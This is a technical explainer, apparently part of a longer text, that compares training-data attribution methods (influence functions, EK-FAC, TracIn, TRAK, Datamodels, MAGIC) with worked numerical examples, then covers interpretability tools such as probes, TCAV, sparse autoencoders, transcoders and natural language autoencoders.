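Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average squared error. Its estimate is 4. The loss on the 10 is (θ − 10)², and its gradient at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The Hessian of the average loss is 2, and the prediction is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing the 10 would change the prediction by ¼ × 1 × ½ × (−12) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, whereas retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would give their exact mean, 2.

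| Number removed | Estimate from the formula | True mean of the rest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In every row, the formula predicts three quarters of the true change. It uses a Hessian built from all four numbers, but only three determine the estimate after one is removed, so the estimate moves a third further than the formula predicts. Removing a number far from the rest changes the estimate a lot, so the error is also large.

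The formula can also miss a larger share of the change when an example's inputs are unusual. Suppose a model predicts the loss on a loan as a multiple of the loan's size, and the data consist of three loans of size 1 and one of size 3. Statisticians call an example's share of the total curvature its leverage. In this model, a loan's leverage is its squared size divided by the sum of the squared sizes, which is 1/12 for each small loan and 9/12 for the large one. The formula captures 11/12 of the effect of removing a small loan but only a quarter of the effect of removing the large one.

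Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage corrects the error. For the number 10, this gives −1.5 ÷ 0.75 = −2, which is exactly right. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse a general version of this correction in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, the remaining error for a model linear in its parameters shrinks relative to the influence as the dataset grows.

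Errors also build up when several examples are removed at once. If 3 and 10 are removed from the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, adding their separate estimates predicts a mean of 2.75, but the true mean of the remaining values is 1.5.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

Deep networks break both conditions of the derivation because their loss has many minima and developers often stop training before reaching one. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and add a small constant λ, known as damping, to each diagonal entry.

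Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between this modified formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a model that carries on from its trained parameters, whereas a model retrained from scratch may settle in a different low point.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
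- If training stopped early, a model that trains further changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software solves the equations only approximately.

The fresh start, damping and early stopping made up most of the gap in every network that Bae and colleagues studied. In most of those networks, the straight-line approximation and the numerical error were at least ten times smaller.

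They concluded that the formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. If θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of training, converged or not, this function gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *D*(*f*(θ, *x*ᵢ), *f*(θˢ, *x*ᵢ)) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

*D* measures how far the new predictions on the training data have moved from the old ones. For squared error, it is the squared difference between them. The middle term decreases as the model fits *z* worse, and the last term is the damping. Minimizing the sum makes the model unlearn one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. For the four numbers, with ε = ¼ and no damping, the minimum is at 2, the same as after true removal. The two quantities differ only when the loss is not a simple bowl or training has not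 finished.

In deep networks, the formula's estimates can differ greatly from the effects of retraining without an example. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, chosen at random and removed one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. They then compared the formula's estimates with the changes in test loss, measured in three ways. For a simple network with two hidden layers, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response, 0.22 with continued training and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09, respectively. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate the low correlations precisely, but they are clearly lower than the correlations with the proximal Bregman response.

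Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a network that had not converged, but they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, tested only the 100 most influential examples, and used a network with just 2,616 parameters.

Bae and colleagues regard their result as a defence of influence functions, which they say accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining without a record. The defence works for finding mislabelled records, because a record that required an unusual adjustment to the model will stand out on either definition. It does not help a developer who wants to claim that the model would have answered differently if a certain document had not been in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the proximal Bregman response as a way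 to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. It avoids them by changing what the formula is meant to estimate, so the estimates come no closer to the results of retraining.

### EK-FAC

Even the modified formula is impractical to compute as written. For an image network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about 400 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using a solver that only multiplies vectors by it. Such solvers can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

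EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian using much smaller matrices. It treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring the entries that link different layers. For each layer, it builds one matrix from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs, and uses their Kronecker product to approximate the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two matrices have a million each. The eigenvalue correction then re-estimates from data how sharply the loss curves along each direction defined by the two matrices.

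Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The curvature has to be fitted only once per model. Computing the gradient of every training passage that might be influential takes more computation. Doing this for the whole training set would cost as much as the original training, which they put at millions of dollars, and a naive implementation would repeat it for every output to be explained. To avoid this repetition, they compressed the gradients for many outputs and held them in memory together, so that one pass over the data served all the outputs.

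They still searched only a fraction of the data, and probably missed passages more influential than those they found. They covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text, and not the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, but did not establish how well that quantity reflects what happens in training.

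Software has since made larger models manageable. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that computes influence scores for models with 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. However, each of its speed tests scored 512 training passages, so the number of passages remains the obstacle to scoring a full training set.

### TracIn

TracIn estimates a training example's influence on a test case using checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the loss on the training example by the gradient of the loss on the test case, entry by entry, and sums the products. It then multiplies each checkpoint's sum by the learning rate, which is the fraction of the gradient that training applied at that point, and adds the results to get the score.

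In the loan model, one training step on a repaid loan, with a learning rate of 0.1, raised the applicant's score by 0.18. In TracIn, a training example's influence is the total effect of the training steps taken on it, measured by the change in loss rather than in score.

It leaves out how later training alters the effect. Each later step on a record with *h* = 1 pulls the parameter back towards the value that suits that record, which shrinks any earlier shift by a fifth. After ten such steps, only 0.02 of the 0.18 remains. Related methods include this decay by multiplying by a factor that depends on the curvature at each later step.

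*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods of this family also assume plain gradient descent, while most modern networks train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. For an image network trained at a moderate learning rate, accounting for AdamW in one of these methods raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.12 to 0.51. At a learning rate ten times higher, the correlation was only 0.09, because the errors of the straight-line approximation grow with step size and accumulate over the rest of training. The true effect in these tests was that of dropping an example from a single training step, whereas leave-one-out drops it from the whole run.

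TracIn needs the training data, the checkpoints and a gradient for each example at each checkpoint. Someone who has only the final parameters can compute just the last term of TracIn's sum over checkpoints, which measures how similar two gradients are at the end of training.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that shrinks the gradients instead of the Hessian. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, so that a training example affects the output only through its gradient, and multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. A gradient of 10 million numbers might become one of 4,000, and a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix can then replace the Hessian. This works because the multiplication roughly preserves the products between gradients on which the formula depends. TRAK repeats the procedure for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data,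 and averages the results.

Tong and colleagues analysed the error from each of these approximations. They proved that treating the network as linear can introduce errors as large as the influence itself, and that projecting to a small number of dimensions adds further large errors. As a result, TRAK's ranking of training examples can differ considerably from the true order. They also proved that TRAK still separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many modern networks. If the results carry over to those networks, a model card could reasonably present TRAK's top 20 examples as an unordered group, but numbering them from 1 to 20 would overstate the ranking's accuracy.

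### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (2022) instead uses large-scale retraining. The procedure draws many random subsets of the training data (each with half the examples, say), trains a model on each, and records each model's output for one test case. A linear regression then predicts that output from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its influence score.

The method requires the training data and the training procedure, but no access to gradients or the network's internals. On CIFAR-10, the regressions predicted the average output of models trained on new subsets almost perfectly. The method takes a great many training runs because each CIFAR-10 regression has 50,000 coefficients to estimate, but the same runs can be reused for any number of test cases.

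The coefficients describe models trained on subsets of that size, where each example has more influence than it would in the full dataset. For example, replacing 3 with 10 raises the mean of two numbers by 3.5, but the mean of four numbers by only 1.75.

The usual test of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score, also comes from this work. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data. The score is the rank correlation between these models' actual outputs and the outputs predicted from the influence scores, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. It does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. In the table for the four numbers, the estimates are in the right order even though each is a quarter smaller than the actual change.

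### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole of training. Each training example gets a weight, initially 1, so the final output is a function of those weights. Training is a chain of updates, and a program works backwards through it from the output. At each update, it calculates how much the examples used there contributed, then carries the gradient back to the parameters before that update. Summing each example's contributions gives the influence function. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the underlying technique and applies it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

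For one test case, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images removed at random, its linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, because Ilyas and Engstrom tested how well each method predicts one specific model, and TRAK is designed to predict the average over many models.

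Exact derivatives still give only a straight-line estimate. For the four numbers, MAGIC would also predict 2.5, and its accuracy on real networks falls as the share of removed data grows. MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so a developer may have to plan for MAGIC before training begins. One workaround is to treat the model after the first few hundred updates as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of data used before then.

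MAGIC also needs more computation for each additional output to be explained. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) share this computation across many outputs by differentiating weighted combinations of them. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 500 backward passes through training gave attributions with an accuracy score of 0.91, while 100 passes gave 0.45.

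| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Training data and procedure | One training run per training example |
| EK-FAC | Final parameters, training data | One curvature fit, then a gradient for each candidate example |
| TracIn | Checkpoints, learning rates, training data | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Several trained models, training data | A gradient for each example in each model |
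| Datamodels | Training data and procedure | A very large number of training runs |
| MAGIC | Training data and a full, repeatable record of a smooth training run | Three to five training runs per output explained |

All of these methods need the training data, so an outsider can't compute or check influence scores unless the developer releases the data as well as the model.

### How randomness in training blurs the target

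Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. A model retrained without one example therefore differs from the original partly because of the missing example and partly by chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two. If *f* is the output after retraining on a given dataset and *f̂* is the prediction of an attribution method, the average squared error is

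E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*)

A better method can reduce the first term on the right, but no method can reduce the second, because it comes from chance and not from the data.

The second term can easily be much larger than the effect of one example. Suppose that removing a past loan lowers an applicant's score by 0.01 on average, while scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take 200 runs with the loan and 200 without it. This is why *Datamodels* compared its predictions with averages over 100 models for each subset.

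Ilyas and Engstrom remove chance from training by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. This gives a definite answer about one specific model, usually the one that a model card describes. But the developer might get a different answer by training again from another starting point. Developers who publish a score should therefore state whether it applies to the released model or to the average model that the same procedure would produce.

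### Influence and text retrieval

One can also connect an output with training data by searching the data for similar text, which takes much less computation. BM25, a standard search formula, scores each passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Exact matching, which the released tool OLMoTrace uses, looks for passages that repeat part of the output word for word.

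These searches do not involve the model. BM25 returns the same passages for a given output and set of training data whether a model trained on that data, a different model or a person wrote the output. Its results show that a passage was available to learn from, but not that the passage changed the model.

Training examples that are similar to a test example can have little influence on the model's prediction, or the opposite influence from the one expected. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found images of 7s that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. In a network that tells dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a certain fish were of dogs.

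Leave-one-out effects can also understate the influence of repeated text. Suppose the chatbot that recommends asking a pharmacist learned to do so from 1,000 patient leaflets with nearly the same wording. Retrieval would find all of them, but the leave-one-out effect of each would be close to zero, because the chatbot would still learn the behaviour from the other 999. Data Shapley addresses this by averaging an example's effect over training subsets of different sizes, including small ones that contain few of the other leaflets, but it requires even more retraining or further approximation.

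Retrieval is still useful for finding where a fact appears in the training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that BM25 was often better than gradient-based methods at identifying the documents that had taught a model an invented fact, although distinctive words in those documents made the search easier.

Some influence studies first use retrieval to narrow the set of passages. In part of their work, Grosse and colleagues used a version of BM25 to select 10,000 passages for each output and computed influence scores only for those. They warn that this "significantly biases the results", since it excludes passages that affected the model without sharing words with the output. A list produced this way shows the most influential passages only among those with wording similar to the output's, and its caption should include that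 limitation.

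## Internal concepts: how they are found and what theory says about them

The loan model has only one activation, *h*, to interpret. A large language model has thousands per layer, so researchers first have to decide whether a concept might be in a single activation, a combination of them, or something more complicated.

### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

A neuron is one position in a layer's list of numbers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in a language model may respond to both French text and program code. Even *h* mixes debts and missed payments, though those two are related.

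One possible reason is that the network stores its concepts at an angle to its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores French as (1, 0) and code as (0, 1), so that each neuron matches one concept. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and code to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now react to both concepts, but no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rotation to show that polysemantic neurons are not in themselves a sign of crowding. Rotation is especially likely in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, no operation there singles out the axes of individual neurons.

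Another reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (numbers per layer). The concepts then have to share neurons, and no rotation can separate them. Mixed neurons can also arise when random initial parameters push several concepts towards the same neuron, even if the network has enough dimensions for all of them.

### Concepts as directions

These explanations treat a concept as a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the neurons. The linear representation hypothesis makes this explicit. It holds that the activation for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum

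*a*(*x*) ≈ ρ₁(*x*)*w*₁ + ρ₂(*x*)*w*₂ + …

where each *w*ⱼ is a fixed direction and ρⱼ(*x*) is how strongly concept *j* is present in the input.

The idea owes much of its appeal to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". This arithmetic works less well for many other analogies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

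The hypothesis has a strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, and a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no single direction for "more Tuesday". Shi and colleagues note that the circle's interpretation is contested, since correlated one-dimensional concepts squeezed into a layer can also form a circle. Many examples support the weak version, but it is hard to see what could refute it. The best-known proofs that concepts become directions cover only a model's last layer, while most interpretability work studies the middle layers.

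Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best example is a small language model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62–75% of the time. When the researchers instead used them to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece was on each square rather than whether it was black or white, which people would naturally try first.

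### How more concepts than dimensions can fit

The smallest case of superposition stores two concepts in one number. Each concept is either absent (0) or present (1), and the activation is the first value minus the second. An activation of 1 means that only the first concept is present, and −1 means that only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the activation is then 0, the same as when both are absent. If each concept is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400. Using the number for only one concept and ignoring the other would cause an error on one input in 20.

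The readout in this scheme treats positive and negative values separately, which a linear formula cannot do. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear formula explains only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. A linear classifier can therefore do badly on a concept that the network stores almost perfectly.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the error of small networks that compress rare concepts. The bounds are tight when the concepts are very rare. These proofs give the superposition account rigorous support in toy models, but how much superposition large trained models use is an empirical question that is harder to settle.

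A layer has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When nearly perpendicular directions represent concepts, the number of concepts active at once is the limit, because each one interferes slightly with reading the others. If a single linear map must read every possible combination accurately, the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of the number of active concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that growth in proportion to the number of active concepts is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, if the reading only has to succeed with high probability on a given input. Vompa argues that networks usually operate under this looser requirement.

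### Starting from a named concept: probes and TCAV

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a named property from a model's activations. To find a direction for French, a researcher collects passages labelled as French or not, records the model's activations on them, and fits a linear classifier, whose weights give a direction in activation space. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation over all passages from the average over the French ones.

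If the probe works on new passages, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing, because many properties of the input are linearly readable in networks with random parameters. Shi and colleagues grade claims about concepts on six levels, from "some decoder can predict it" up to "the account predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to", and a successful probe supports only the lowest two. Supporting a higher-level claim requires changing the activations. For example, researchers found single neurons that detect French in language models of different sizes and switched them off. The loss on French text rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model barely depended on its neuron, even though the neuron detected French very well.

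A probe may also find a boundary without finding a usable direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes the two properties. A classifier could tell pictures of three objects from pictures of two even if going from two to three moved the activation in different directions for apples and cars. Adding a "three" direction to the activation might then work for apples but not for cars.

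TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) goes a step further and measures whether a prediction is sensitive to the concept. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They first train a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each zebra picture, they then compute

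S(*x*) = ∇*g*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *g* gives the zebra score as a function of the activation. S is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. To guard against chance, the researcher repeats the procedure with other random pictures and checks that the scores differ from those for meaningless directions.

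The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so even a tiny positive effect on nearly every picture produces a score close to 1. S is a gradient, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the stripes altogether. Probes and TCAV can find only the concepts that someone thought to test.

### Starting from no concept: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Nobody names the entries beforehand. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each entry:

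*z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

The decoder adds up the entries' directions, which are the columns of a matrix *D*, in proportion to those strengths:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation misses the original. The second penalizes the total strength used, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, although only about 12 million of them ever became active. The number of entries is not the number of concepts. Gemma Scope, the paper introducing a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that many entries probably overlap.

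The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small. If an activation consists of one concept at strength 1 and the dictionary contains its exact direction, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the encoder outputs 0.9 instead of 1. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths for each activation. Other designs change the first term of the loss, because squared error favors directions that vary most, whether or not they affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a standard autoencoder that used 593 entries for the region around one high-variance direction, while a version trained partly on the model's output used two. Removing that direction after the first word barely changed the output.

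### Three directions in a plane

An example with two dimensions and three concepts shows what the encoder can and cannot recover. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

*w*₁ = (0, 1), *w*₂ = (0.87, −0.5), *w*₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Let the dictionary contain exactly these directions, and let the encoder take the positive part of the activation's dot product with each.

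| True strengths | Activation | Dot products | Strengths read | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.43, 0.25) |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.3) | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0, 0.3) |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When one concept is active, the interference is negative, so the encoder removes it and recovery is exact. When two are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's dot product by 0.5. The encoder then outputs 0.5 for both, and the rebuilt activation has the right direction but half its true length. In the third row, taken from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), all three concepts are present but the encoder misses two of them. In the last row, the concepts cancel completely, so no decoder could distinguish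 "all three" from "none".

Cui and colleagues proved that if concepts are so rare that two are almost never active together, and the dictionary has as many entries as concepts, the true directions are the only solution with the lowest reconstruction error. Their further claim that the true directions remain an optimum for less rare concepts and for larger dictionaries can't be right in general. A dictionary of four entries pointing up, down, left and right rebuilds every activation in this plane perfectly, even though it contains only one of the three concepts. It therefore has a lower error than the true directions whenever two concepts are active together.

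The sparsity penalty counts against that dictionary. To rebuild *w*₂ alone, it needs "right" at 0.87 and "down" at 0.5, a total strength of 1.37, whereas the concept's own direction needs only 1. But the penalty can also favour a dictionary with an entry that isn't a true concept. If concepts 1 and 2 often occur together, a fourth entry pointing along *w*₁ + *w*₂ rebuilds the pair at a total strength of 1, while the two true concepts would need 2, so the dictionary with the combined entry has a lower loss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found in synthetic data that a dictionary can reconstruct well but recover the true directions poorly.

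### How a dictionary entry gets its label

Training produces directions and strengths but no names. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress, nothing in the loss even requires the entries to be understandable. The names come from a separate procedure:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the entry is most active.
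2. Have a person, or more often a language model, read those passages and write a label for what they share.
3. Use the label to predict how active the entry will be on other passages, and compare the predictions with the real strengths.
4. Intervene by suppressing the entry or raising its strength while the model runs, and check that the output changes as the label implies.

The first step can mislead because it uses only the passages on which an entry is most active. In the chatbot that was asked about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, an entry might be most active on passages about dangerous drug combinations and weakly active on every question about health. The top passages would suggest the label "drug interactions", but the weaker ones would show that this label is too narrow. The prediction test can catch the error if it includes both kinds of passage. But it cannot distinguish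 what an entry responds to from something that merely appears alongside it in the test passages, so a label that scores well may fail on different text.

An entry can also fail to activate where its label applies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this failure, known as absorption, as a result of the sparsity objective whenever concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that begin with S and another for "snake". The objective favors having the "snake" entry also carry the information about the first letter, because that activates one entry instead of two. The first entry then activates on "sun" and "stone" but not on "snake", and an auditor who used it to search for words beginning with S would miss some of them without any warning.

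Interventions are the strongest of these tests. In the best-known example, researchers raised the strength of an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model began writing about the bridge. This shows that the entry affects the output as expected from its label, though another label might fit the result too. If strengthening the chatbot's entry produces more advice to see a pharmacist, both "drug interactions" and "health questions" fit. A better test would strengthen it during a question about a sprained ankle, where a warning about mixing medicines would be expected only if the entry represents "drug interactions".

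### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from there to the next point. A transcoder is trained on that step. It takes the input to one block of the network and learns to produce the block's output, again through a large dictionary with few active entries. Each entry has one direction, *u*, for reading the input and another, *d*, for writing to the output.

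This makes connections easy to compute. If an entry is active at strength *z*, its direct contribution to a later entry is *z* × (*d* · *u*′), where *u*′ is the later entry's reading direction. With a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to what the later entry receives. An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single prompt, from the input words through the active entries to the predicted word. It also includes nodes for what the transcoders failed to reproduce, so readers can see how much of the path is unexplained.

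Šekrst and Geld recount the standard example, in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed an entry for "Texas" becoming active before the answer, "Austin". This was only a hypothesis about how the model had reached its answer, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas entry and substituting one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

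The entries in such a graph belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute trained to imitate the original model. Mechanisms that produce the same outputs count as equally good imitations, so the substitute may work differently from the original. The intervention partly addresses this worry because it changed the original model's answer, and a substitute that misdescribed the computation would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. The larger problem in practice is that each graph covers only one prompt and takes a great deal of human effort to interpret, so a handful of published graphs is little evidence of how a model handles other prompts.

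### Translating activations into text

Several tools turn an activation directly into words without using the dictionary. The oldest, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of a language model and applies the final step that normally scores candidate next words, producing a ranking of single words. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but researchers must already know the answers to the questions used in training.

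*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for known answers. The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to reconstruct the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions.

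This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of those summaries. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explained 30–40% of the variance in activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

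The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This steering succeeded only about half the time, making the second line end in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

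The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also gain unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests improved early in training but some later got worse. Both papers offer partial remedies. Chen models the whole range of activations that would fit each description, rather than reconstructing a single one,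 and uses that model to train the verbaliser. Bazzani and Mossing draw on several layers and positions at once.

Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself. A good reconstruction proves that the text contained enough information to pick out the activation, but a text can do that while misdescribing it. With the three directions in the plane, "concepts 1 and 2 are both active" and "concept 3 is active in reverse" lead to the same activation, so either sentence would score equally well on reconstruction. The objection doesn't defeat the mouse experiment, which tested the description against the model's behaviour. Without such a test, a description is a hypothesis to follow up, whatever share of the variance it explains.

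### What identifiability means

If different accounts can rebuild the same activations, it matters which one training produces. A method is identifiable if the data leave only one answer, apart from trivial differences. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A method is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same result each time, and structurally identifiable if that result also matches the true factors behind the data. Anyone can check the first by training twice, but checking the second requires knowing the true concepts, which nobody does for a real language model.

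Two sparse autoencoders give the same result if they learn the same dictionary and their encoders assign the same strengths to its entries for each activation. Differences in the order or signs of the entries do not count, since they do not change the content. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable strengths. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and the encoder may use two entries at a time. It can rebuild the activation (1, 1) from the first two at strength 1 each or from the last two at strength about 0.75 each. Two autoencoders with this dictionary could therefore use entirely different entries for the same activation and have the same reconstruction error.

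A classical result rules this out for some dictionaries. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a description using *m* entries is unique if the spark is greater than 2*m*. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active concept but not for two. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible. An earlier uniqueness result for sparse autoencoders relies on the spark and also requires perfect reconstruction, which no real autoencoder achieves.

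Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello obtain a weaker guarantee from conditions closer to practice. Two autoencoders trained on the same kind of data, with at most *k* entries active at a time, will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths if both meet four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is below a small bound ε for practically every activation.
- Entries that occur in the data are distinct enough. For any two inputs, take all the entries active on either one. Any weighted sum of those entries must have a squared length within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of the squared weights, which is what nearly perpendicular directions would give.
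- Entries occur in varied company. Each entry must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and any two entries must sometimes appear separately, in inputs that have no active entries in common.
- Strengths vary freely. When a given set of entries is active, their strengths must not be tied together, for example by always keeping the same ratio.

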